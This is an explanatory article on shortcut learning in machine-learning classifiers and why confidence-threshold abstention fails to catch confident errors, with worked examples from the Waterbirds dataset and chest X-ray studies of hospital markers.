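# Confident errors caused by shortcut learning, and what they mean for abstention

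## What are shortcut learning and abstention?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model learns to rely on a feature that merely accompanied the right answer in its training examples. The model can then make errors on cases where that feature no longer accompanies the right answer. Abstention is a safeguard against errors in which the model withholds an answer, or refers the case to a person, when its confidence score is below a chosen threshold. This safeguard can miss errors caused by shortcuts because their confidence scores can be very high.

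Suppose a program sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, and abstains when its confidence is below 0.8. Because one picture of a mallard is blurred, the program scores "landbird" at only 0.55 and "waterbird" at 0.45, and a person checks the picture instead. Another picture is sharp and shows a woodpecker over a lake. Because nearly all the lakes in the training pictures had waterbirds on them, the program scores "waterbird" at 0.97, and the wrong answer goes out unchecked.

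### Cues and shortcuts

The bird in this example is the core feature, the part of the input that bears on the answer wherever people use the model. The lake is a spurious feature, or cue, which goes with the answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, distinguishes spurious correlations, which are properties of the data, from shortcuts, which exist only once a model bases its decisions on those correlations. A dataset can therefore contain many cues that a given model ignores.

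Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. The survey points out that if the task were to name the habitat, the lake would be the core feature and the bird the spurious cue. It also separates cues by origin. Ducks spend their time on water, so that correlation exists in the world, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is correlated with them because of how the pictures were collected. Adding pictures from other photographers might weaken the signature's correlation, but they would still show ducks on water.

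The bird example comes from a dataset called Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built to study the problem. They cut birds out of their original photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 5% have land, and for landbirds the proportions are the other way round. Of the 4,795 training pictures only 56 show a waterbird on land. Those 56, together with the landbirds on water, are bias-conflicting cases, in which the cue points to the wrong answer. (The term appears in *Learning from Failure* (2020), which describes a training method that gives such cases extra weight.)

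Ordinary testing does not expose a shortcut. The training and test sets are usually random splits of the same data, so any cue in the first is also in the second. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In the paper's best-known example, a model that has seen cows mostly on grass may recognise them there but fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

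"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a toy experiment in which a small neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left corner, and every moon was in one of the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved to other positions, because it had learned to classify them by location. At least three rules would have passed the first test: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures with the same layout could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

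A formal version exists. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split the input into a core part and a spurious part and state two conditions, where y is the thing to predict:

- In training, the spurious part and y are dependent given the core part. Someone who already knew the core part could still predict y better by looking at the cue.
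- In deployment, the spurious part and y are independent given the core part. The cue adds nothing.

The definition fits only cases where the core part leaves some doubt about the answer. If the core part settled the answer completely, no cue could add anything to it, even in training, and the first condition would fail. In Waterbirds, the core part therefore has to be what a model can extract from the pixels of a small or half-turned bird, rather than the species, which fully determines the label.

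Others define the term differently. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three usages: a feature that fails when the data change, a feature with no causal link to the label, and a feature that a small adversarial alteration can overturn. The first best fits the cases in medicine and driving. For instance, a hospital's metal marker on an X-ray can mislead a model without anyone tampering with the image.

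### From scores to abstention

A classifier computes one raw score per label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability for label k is pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zₖ is the raw score for that label. With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 0.2 gives the leading label a probability of 0.55, as with the blurred mallard, and a difference of 3.5 gives it 0.97, as with the woodpecker. The formula uses only the scores, so the probability doesn't show which part of the picture produced the difference.

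The largest of these probabilities is the usual measure of confidence, and the system gives an answer only if its confidence clears a threshold. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes this setup in deployed vision models, where the system accepts confident predictions automatically and a confident error therefore goes unnoticed. A wrong answer with enough confidence to clear the threshold is a silent failure.

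A threshold can be judged by its coverage, which is the share of cases the model answers, and its selective accuracy, which is the share of answered cases that are right. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) applies the same scheme to language models, but replaces selective accuracy with selective risk, the average loss on answered cases. The table lists ten invented photographs from highest confidence to lowest. In each row, the last two columns give the result of setting the threshold at that row's confidence, so that the model answers that case and every case above it.

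| Photograph | Model's answer | Confidence | Right? | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallard on a lake | waterbird | 0.99 | yes | 10% | 100% |
| Sparrow in a wood | landbird | 0.98 | yes | 20% | 100% |
| Woodpecker over a lake | waterbird | 0.97 | no | 30% | 67% |
| Gull on the sea | waterbird | 0.95 | yes | 40% | 75% |
| Wren in a bamboo grove | landbird | 0.92 | yes | 50% | 80% |
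| Jay in a wood | landbird | 0.88 | yes | 60% | 83% |
| Pelican on a lake | waterbird | 0.81 | yes | 70% | 86% |
| Puffin in a wood | landbird | 0.74 | no | 80% | 75% |
| Finch in a wood, blurred | landbird | 0.62 | yes | 90% | 78% |
| Mallard on a lake, blurred | landbird | 0.55 | no | 100% | 70% |

Without a threshold, the model answers everything and gets 70% right. A threshold of 0.8 removes two errors and one right answer, which cuts coverage to 70% and raises selective accuracy to 86%. People add a threshold in the hope of trading coverage for accuracy in this way.

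The trade-off between coverage and selective accuracy depends on the order in which a model accepts cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real models with an ideal one that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the ideal selective accuracy is 100% at any coverage up to 70%, and 70% divided by the coverage after that. On the ten photographs, selective accuracy at 70% coverage is 14 points below the ideal, and the woodpecker accounts for the whole gap.

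Calibration is a different property. A model is calibrated over a set of cases if its confidence matches its accuracy on them. For example, nine in ten of the answers it gives at 0.9 confidence should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups cases into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, giving larger bins more weight. The model's average confidence on the ten photographs is 84% and its accuracy is 70%, so it is overconfident. Rescaling its scores could correct the average, but Rabanser and Papernot show that the common rescaling methods rarely change the order of the cases, and the woodpecker would still have the third-highest confidence.

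Calibration also depends on the set of examples used to measure it. Suppose a model classifies 100 pictures with 0.95 confidence each and gets 95 right. It is perfectly calibrated over all 100, but the five errors may all be birds on the wrong background, and on those five its accuracy is zero despite its 0.95 confidence.

### Chow's rule and what it assumes

The classic rule for setting the threshold goes back to Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Under this rule, a model rejects a case, meaning it abstains, when the probability of the most likely label falls below a threshold. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of c. If the top label has probability p, answering carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so abstaining is better whenever p is below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*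 (2020) shows that in the two-label case, with c at 0.2, the model should answer only when one label has a probability above 0.8. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the same kind of rule is also best when the goal is to fix a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage instead of setting a penalty for abstention.

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, stress that Chow proved his rule optimal on the assumption that the true probabilities are exactly known, which in practice they never are. A real system uses the model's estimates instead. Fumera and colleagues give an example in which errors in these estimates prevent any single threshold from selecting the best set of cases to reject. They propose a separate threshold for each label. This gave higher accuracy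 than Chow's rule at equal rejection rates on remote-sensing images of farmland that combined optical and radar measurements.

Their example, though, puts the bad estimates where the two labels overlap and treats the estimates as sound where the labels are well separated. A shortcut can do the reverse. A model that reads only the background, trained on pictures in which 95 of every 100 lakes had a waterbird, will score a lake at 0.95. If it is then used where lakes appear equally often behind both kinds of bird, half of its answers on lake pictures will be wrong. They will all still score 0.95, and with c at 0.2 the rule will accept every one. Chow's reasoning still holds, but the rule is using a probability that was right for the training pictures and is wrong for the new ones.

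The literature on abstention does allow for models that have learned the wrong thing. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), gives two grounds for rejecting a case. One is novelty, when an input is too unlike the training data. The other is ambiguity, which covers any region where the learned model departs from the true relationship and so, in principle, includes shortcut errors. Such regions are hard to recognise. The survey notes that when the decision to abstain is based on the model's own confidence, it depends heavily on the quality of that measure. A confidence of 0.97 for a woodpecker gives no sign that the model may be wrong.

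### Three claims that need separate evidence

Reports of shortcut learning often conflate three claims: that a model uses a cue, that it makes errors because of the cue, and that it makes those errors with high confidence. A model can use a cue without making errors because of it, and it can make such errors without being highly confident.

One can show that a model uses a cue by changing only that cue and checking whether the output changes. Tanaka and colleagues could do this unusually cleanly with models that predict, from features describing a mathematical problem, which of two search algorithms will do better on it. Some algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the values unevenly while keeping their order changes the features but not the algorithms' behaviour. When the values were stretched, one model's R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, dropped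 from 0.85 to 0.23. The correct answers had not changed, so the model must have been relying on information that the algorithms do not use. Relying on a cue does not always cause errors, however, since a model that identifies mallards by the lake will be right about nearly all of them.

The harm from a shortcut shows up in the worst group, the combination of label and cue on which the model is least accurate when it answers every test case. Sagawa and colleagues' standard model scored 97.3% on average on Waterbirds and 60.0% on its worst group. (The average weights the groups by their share of the training data, so it reflects conditions in which the cue mostly holds.) With an average that high, so weak a group must be small, and the small groups are the two in which bird and background disagree. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, accuracy on the worst group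 fell to 6.7% while the average stayed at 93.8%. Guessing between two labels would get about half right, so a lack of information cannot explain 6.7%, and something must have been pushing the model towards the wrong label. Part of the cause may be a bias towards landbirds, which outnumber waterbirds by roughly three to one in training. To show that the background caused a particular error, one would have to paste the same bird onto the other background and find that the model then labels it correctly.

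These figures don't measure confidence. A model that gets 60% of a group right might make its errors at a confidence of 0.55, where a threshold would stop them, or at 0.97. We can only tell which from the confidence scores on the wrong answers. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), a study of classifiers that flag toxic text, reports a suitable measure, the share of all errors made at a confidence of 0.8 or more. For the ten photographs, that share is one in three.

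A confident error does not show that a model learned a shortcut. Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, name spurious correlations as only one of the reasons neural networks are overconfident on cases they get wrong. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a language model that runs on users' own devices and asked it to state its confidence in words. Its stated confidence averaged about 99% and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.529 on trivia questions and 0.519 on arithmetic problems, where 0.5 is chance. A model that claims near-certainty about almost everything will be confident in its errors whatever their cause.

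## Why can a model be confident when its shortcut misleads it?

A shortcut can produce confident errors even in a model that computes its probabilities perfectly. If a cue was right in nearly all the training cases, the data support high confidence in whatever answer it points to, and the model can be just as confident in the few cases where the cue is wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose a program classifies chest X-rays as pneumonia or healthy, and the two classes are equally common. The core feature is the appearance of the lung, which on its own indicates the right answer 75% of the time. The cue is the style of metal marker in the corner of the image. The ward with the sickest patients uses its own style, so the marker indicates the right answer 95% of the time. The two features are independent given the label, so within each class the lung is equally likely to mislead whether or not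 the marker does.

An ideal model combines them by Bayes' rule. The odds start at 1 to 1, and each feature multiplies the odds of the answer it points to, the lung by 0.75/0.25 = 3 and the marker by 0.95/0.05 = 19. When the features agree, the odds are 57 to 1, which is a probability of 98.3%. When they disagree, the odds are 19 to 3 in favour of the marker's answer, or 86.4%. The model therefore always gives the marker's answer, and the lung only raises or lowers its confidence. On 10,000 X-rays the results are:

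| Lung points to | Marker points to | X-rays | Confidence | Model right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right answer | right answer | 7,125 | 98.3% | yes |
| wrong answer | right answer | 2,375 | 86.4% | yes |
| right answer | wrong answer | 375 | 86.4% | no |
| wrong answer | wrong answer | 125 | 98.3% | no |

The model gets 95% of the X-rays right. It is also perfectly calibrated, since 7,125 of the 7,250 answers it gives with 98.3% confidence are right, as are 2,375 of the 2,750 it gives with 86.4% confidence. Yet it is wrong on all 500 bias-conflicting X-rays, with an average confidence of 89%.

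With a threshold of 0.9, the model abstains whenever the features disagree. Coverage falls to 72.5%, selective accuracy rises to 98.3%, and errors fall from 5% of all cases to 1.25%. But a person has to check 2,375 right answers to catch 375 wrong ones. The model still answers 125 bias-conflicting X-rays and gets all of them wrong, which accounts for the remaining errors, because the lung happens to be misleading on those X-rays too.

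At a lower threshold of 0.8, which Chow's rule sets for an abstention penalty of 0.2, the model still answers everything and makes all 500 errors. The rule is working as designed, because answering when the features disagree carries an average penalty of 0.136, which is less than the penalty for abstaining.

The gain from the 0.9 threshold also depends on the marker and the lung misleading the model independently. Suppose patients with misleading markers tend to have lungs that are harder to read, so the lung misleads on half of the bias-conflicting X-rays instead of a quarter. If the lung is still right on 75% of X-rays overall, an ideal model's confidence when the features agree drops only to 96.7%, and 250 errors clear the threshold instead of 125.

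Abstention works even less well for a model that ignores the lung altogether. This model gives the same answer as the ideal model on every X-ray, so it has the same 95% accuracy and makes the same 500 errors. It is also perfectly calibrated, because it is always 95% confident and is right 95% of the time. But no confidence threshold can separate its errors from its right answers, because any threshold up to 0.95 accepts every answer and any higher one rejects them all. The two models have the same accuracy and calibration error, even though abstention helps only with the ideal one.

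### When the marker becomes less reliable

If the ideal model is used unchanged at a hospital where the marker is right only half the time, its confidence is still 98.3% whenever the features agree, but those answers are right only 75% of the time, which is the accuracy of the lung feature alone. The table gives the results at hospitals with different markers, all with a threshold of 0.9.

| Marker right | Accuracy without a threshold | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Confident errors per 10,000 |
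|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 72.5% | 98.3% | 125 |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 90.0% | 625 |
| 50% | 50% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 1,250 |
| 5% | 5% | 27.5% | 13.6% | 2,375 |

Coverage falls as the marker gets worse, because the features disagree more often. A hospital that tracked how often the model abstains might notice the drop before it had any confirmed diagnoses. It would get no such warning from the marker-only model, which would still answer every X-ray. Where the marker is right half the time, that model would make 5,000 confident errors per 10,000 X-rays.

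Ordinary training can produce the same behaviour as the calculated ideal model. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) analyses logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, on two features with the same structure. If the core feature is imperfect and the cue is more accurate in training, the trained model gives the cue's answer in every case. If the core feature is perfect, training still puts some weight on the cue, but less than on the core feature. The model then makes no errors, and the cue only lowers its score on bias-conflicting cases.

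Whether following the cue does harm depends on where people use the model. In one of Li's simulations, the core feature is right 77.5% of the time and the cue 90% of the time in training, so the model learns to follow the cue. At a site where the cue is right 85% of the time, the model is wrong in 15% of cases, which is better than the 22.5% it would get wrong by relying on the core feature. But it is wrong in 65% of cases at a site where the cue is right 35% of the time, and the training data doesn't show which kind of site the model will be used at.

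### Calibrated on average, wrong in a group

The two models in the worked example have what *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls top-label calibration, which holds only on average over all the cases. Gopalan and Hu point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) that a predictor of disease risk can be calibrated over the general population and still be badly wrong for patients with a particular medical history, if those patients are too few to have much effect on the overall figure.

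The marker's 95% accuracy could be an average over sites where its reliability differs. Suppose nine in ten X-rays come from a hospital where the marker is always right, and one in ten from a clinic where it is right half the time. The marker is then right 95% of the time overall, so a model that relies only on the marker and is 95% confident in every answer is perfectly calibrated over all the X-rays. At the clinic, however, half of those answers are wrong.

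Gopalan and Hu describe a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within each of many chosen subgroups as well as overall. If the clinic were one of the subgroups, the marker-only model would fail this standard. But the standard depends on choosing the right subgroups, and choosing them by the cue doesn't help. In the original example, the ideal model is calibrated both among X-rays with the ward's marker and among those with the other marker. Its errors fall on the bias-conflicting cases, which nobody can identify from the two features without already knowing the diagnosis.

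Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, go further and treat calibration within each cue group as the cause of these confident errors. They studied pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, so a drain in the image is a cue for the disease. Ordinary training tends to calibrate a model separately for images with and without a drain, matching each group's rate of disease in the training data. If 75% of the training images with a drain show a pneumothorax, an image with a drain and an uninformative lung will score 0.75. On a test set where drains are equally common in sick and healthy patients, the right score would be 0.5. The model is then overconfident about disease when there is a drain and underconfident when there is none. Kina and Petersen found this pattern in a classifier built on a large pretrained image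 model.

They also trained a standard network on data in which 75% of the pneumothorax images had a drain and 75% of the others had none. They measured its ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing. AUROC was 0.995 when the sick patients had drains and the healthy ones did not. When the drains were the other way round, it was 0.226, so the network usually scored the healthy patient higher. The network had still learned something about the lung, since AUROC was 0.73 in both tests after the researchers adjusted the scores of the two drain groups to a common rate of disease. The exact figures are uncertain because the test sets were small, at 100 images, and a second model had supplied the drain labels, but the gap between 0.995 and 0.226 is far too large to be explained by these limitations.

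### Why training favours the cue

In the worked example, the model relies on the cue because it is more accurate than the core feature. A model can also rely on a cue because it is easier to learn, even when the core feature is at least as accurate.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gave an influential early demonstration of simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. The paper measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in a boundary between the classes. If all the positive examples have high values and all the negative ones have low values, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four.

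Researchers trained networks on data containing one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which could predict the label perfectly on its own. To see which features the networks used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which removed its information about the label. Shuffling the simple feature left the networks guessing, but they performed just as well as before when all the complex features were shuffled, even when there were 249 of them. Shuffling the complex features also barely changed the raw scores. This matters for abstention because a network of this kind, like the marker-only model, is about as confident when every complex feature contradicts the simple one as when they all agree.

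The same happened with images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten zero on top of each photograph of a car and a handwritten one on top of each photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use the digit and ignored the photograph, although one could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

In another experiment, the simple feature was only 95% accurate, while each complex feature was 100% accurate. Networks trained on the complex features alone scored 100% on test data. Networks that were also given the simple feature relied on it exclusively and scored about 95%, and an extensive search over training settings did not fix this. Ensembles had the same dependence. An ideal model would have ignored the simple feature, so the preference for it came from training rather than from the evidence in the data.

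These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that real spurious features tend to be simple. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that such demonstrations used datasets in which features are easy to define, and gives a general definition for small networks. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a cue is also easier to learn the more strongly it correlates with the label. On Waterbirds, a network trained from scratch first learned to call every picture a landbird, because most of them were. This supports the suspicion that a bias towards the larger class partly caused the low worst-group accuracy (6.7%) after one pass through the data.

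*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a network can learn a cue first and then fail to learn the core feature. Each input in the paper's model is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Neither number alone predicts the label, so a network has to learn to combine them. The third number is the cue, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of cases, though an ideal model would not need it. The remaining numbers are noise.

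The network has two layers, and it learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on one batch of examples at a time. The proof follows the weights through two phases:

- At first, the weights on the cue grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR feature also grow in proportion to their size, but they get a much smaller initial push, by a factor of roughly the square root of d. By the end of this phase the network's answers follow the cue on nearly every input.
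- After that, the network already classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, so they produce little pressure for further change. The growth of the XOR feature becomes exponentially small as the margin widens, and the network never catches up within the period that the theorem covers.

As d increases, accuracy at the end of that period approaches 100% where the cue is right and 0% where it is wrong. Without the cue, the same amount of training would have been roughly enough to learn XOR.

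LaBonte and Muthukumar also show that the margins in the second phase are "equal and opposite", meaning that the score on a bias-conflicting case is about as far on the wrong side of the decision boundary as the score on an ordinary case is on the right side. The network is about as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so a confidence threshold cannot separate its errors from its correct answers. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this confidence is close to 1, because the margin it establishes grows very slowly with d.

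The assumptions are restrictive. The inputs are binary, there is one core feature and one cue, the network has two layers, and every batch consists of new examples. The most important condition, which only the second phase needs, is that λ shrinks towards zero as d grows, so bias-conflicting cases become vanishingly rare. In simulations with a larger, fixed share of these cases, the network eventually learned XOR and classified both groups correctly, although it also kept the cue. A network can therefore stop making the errors caused by a cue it learned first, if training includes enough bias-conflicting cases.

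Li and colleagues observed such a change in coloured handwritten digits, where a network learned the colour quickly and the digit became dominant only later. Their game-theoretic analysis also suggests that batch size matters: training on all the data at once favours the shortcut, while the random variation in small batches favours the core feature. This need not conflict with the XOR result, which requires large batches. But their analysis assumes that the network has already formed separate parts for the cue and the core feature, so it explains less about how a shortcut first arises.

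### Why a test from the same source hides the problem

On a test set drawn at random from the same X-rays, the developers would see 95% accuracy, perfect calibration and a selective accuracy of 98.3% at a threshold of 0.9. These figures would all be correct for that hospital, but the developers could not tell from them that the model always gives the marker's answer.

Choosing between models by their accuracy on such data also favors the shortcut. A model that read only the lung would score 75% and lose to the marker-only model, although it would be the better choice at any hospital where the marker was right less than 75% of the time. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that choosing settings by accuracy on validation data with the same correlation produced models that relied heavily on the cue. When the cue was very simple,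 such as the brightness of the background or a watermark on a photograph, the models used almost nothing else, and accuracy in the worst group was close to 0%. Many of them still scored 100% on the rare training examples where the cue conflicted with the label, because they had overfitted to those examples, so checking them would not have revealed the problem.

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of real and fake news articles. All the real articles came from a single news agency and the fake ones from other outlets, so a model could succeed by recognising the publisher's style. Verma measured performance by F₁, which combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that are flagged, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. A classifier given only each article's subject label scored 1.000. After Verma removed these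 labels, the agency's name and duplicate articles, a simple word-counting model still scored 0.981, and it scored 0.926 without its 1,000 most influential words. The cue was therefore spread across the whole style of writing and could not be removed by deleting a single marker.

The problem was harder to see in a stronger model. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, scored 0.9995 on validation data from the same topics. On articles about different topics, its average precision, which measures how well it ranked fake articles above real ones, fell by 12.9 points, compared with 5.2 for the simple model. On LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked claims, all the models ranked true and false statements barely better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.57. LIAR's claims are much shorter than news articles, so the change of format may explain some of that drop. The change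 of topic is a cleaner test, and DistilBERT's near-perfect validation score did not predict its drop there either.

A test can expose a shortcut only if it changes the relationship between the cue and the label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) illustrates the problem with a correlation that holds in the training data and reverses in the test data. In the worked example, reversing the marker would cut accuracy from 95% to 5%, and making it uninformative would cut it to 50%. Either test would reveal the shortcut, but the developers would first have to suspect the marker and know which images had which style.

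Measuring calibration on same-source data protects against shortcuts no better than measuring accuracy does, and it can even make a model that depends on shortcuts look better. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) fine-tuned five language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight text-classification tasks. They counted a prediction as shortcut-driven if the three words that most influenced it were also among the words most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. For every model and task, more than half of the predictions met this test.

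The clearest comparison is between sorting news stories by topic and detecting hate speech. Shortcuts drove 92% to 97% of predictions in the news task and 92% to 95% in the hate speech task, but the expected calibration error was only 0.01 for news and between 0.36 and 0.48 for hate speech. Bihani and Rayz attribute the difference to whether the shortcuts led to right answers. Words such as "President" usually indicate world news, so confidence based on them was justified on that dataset. Relying on shortcuts led to errors in other cases, such as when one of the models filed a story about relations between the United States and "oil-rich Venezuela" under business.

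They also conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their results support this less firmly. The trend holds for judging whether sentences are grammatical, where BERT had both the largest share of shortcut-driven predictions and the lowest calibration error. On a question-sorting task, BERT had the largest share too, at 97%, but its calibration error of 0.39 was by far the highest. The measure of shortcut use is broad, since it counts "awesome" in a positive review as a shortcut, and most people would call that a core feature. Even if the trend doesn't hold, a low calibration error is no evidence that a model has avoided shortcuts, because the news-topic and hate-speech tasks had nearly the same reliance on such words but calibration errors at opposite extremes.

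## What did the chest X-ray studies find about hospital markers?

The hospital marker in the worked example has a real counterpart. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in them. They wanted to know whether a network that does well on new images from its training hospitals also does well on images from other hospitals.

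| Hospital system | X-rays | Patients | X-rays with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

Zech and colleagues attribute Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate partly to its patients. Most of its images came from portable scanners, which staff use at the bedside when patients are too ill to go to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Labelling may also have raised the rate, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present even when a report mentioned it only as a possibility.

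With rates this far apart, a rule that uses only the hospital can look like a good diagnostic test. The researchers measured performance by AUROC (AUC in their paper), a ranking measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a rule could give every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. About 92% of the pneumonia images in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. With only two possible scores and ties counted as half, AUROC is the average of those two shares, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 from a rule of this kind.

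### Results at familiar and unfamiliar hospitals

The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUROC of each network on images it had not seen in training.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
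| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The joint model scored 0.931 on the combined test set and 0.815 at Indiana. The Indiana score was the best any of the three networks achieved there, and slightly better than the joint model's separate results at NIH and Mount Sinai, although Geirhos and colleagues describe the performance at new hospitals as "surprisingly low". The 0.931 is therefore the score that needs explaining. Recognising the hospital can help to rank patients in the combined set, but it cannot within a single hospital.

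To catch 95% of the pneumonia cases in the combined set, the joint model had to flag 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia. To catch the same share at Indiana, or at NIH alone, it had to flag 77%. A buyer who saw only the combined result would expect far fewer false alarms in screening than either hospital would get.

These comparisons do not prove that the joint model recognised the hospital. The model trained only at Mount Sinai also did better on the combined set (0.862) than at either hospital alone, although it could not have learned from its training data that one hospital had more pneumonia than another. It may have given higher scores to patients who looked sicker, and more of those were at Mount Sinai.

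### Changing the prevalence on purpose

To separate these explanations, Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and equal rates in men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The researchers trained a network on each cohort, then tested it on other images from the same two hospitals and on the Indiana images. The fourth column shows the calculated score for sorting by hospital alone, if cases in the test images were divided between the hospitals as they were in the training cohort.

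| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals | Hospital alone | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.76 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.71 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.50 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.71 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.76 | 0.683 |

When the two training hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did equally well there and at Indiana. As their rates moved apart, it did better at the training hospitals and worse at Indiana.

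This experiment is the strongest causal evidence in the study because the researchers set the strength of the cue themselves and kept the two hospitals, the number of patients, the overall rate of disease and the type of network the same. The experiment also rules out that the models were only responding to sicker-looking patients at Mount Sinai. If they were, moving the pneumonia cases to NIH should have made the results worse, but AUROC rose from 0.739 to 0.849.

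The fall at Indiana would be expected if the networks relied too much on clues to the hospital and too little on the lung, but it is less certain. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence intervals for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819) and the cohort most skewed towards Mount Sinai (0.552 to 0.730) overlap. The experiment also doesn't show which part of the image revealed the hospital.

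### The metal token

Geirhos and colleagues give the popular account of this study. They write that the pneumonia model had learned to identify hospitals, for example by detecting a hospital-specific metal token, and could predict fairly well "without learning much about pneumonia at all".

Technicians place a token at the corner of a chest X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, and its style varies between hospitals. Zech and colleagues saw the token in the heat maps of a network they had trained to identify the hospital, not the one they had trained to detect pneumonia. The hospital network correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. Its heat maps, which highlight the regions that most influenced an answer, often lit up at the token.

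Removing the token would probably not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions and checked which regions were enough, on their own, for the network to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. On average, 36 of the 49 were. Each region also carries some information from its surroundings, so a region near the token may have contained information from it. Even so, the result suggests that differences in scanning, processing or image compression left identifying traces across the whole image.

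The pneumonia models had also learned more than which hospital an image came from. When tested on images from one hospital at a time, the joint model had an AUROC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. We can't attribute all of this performance to signs of disease in the lungs, because there were also cues within the hospitals. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency department images without error on 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

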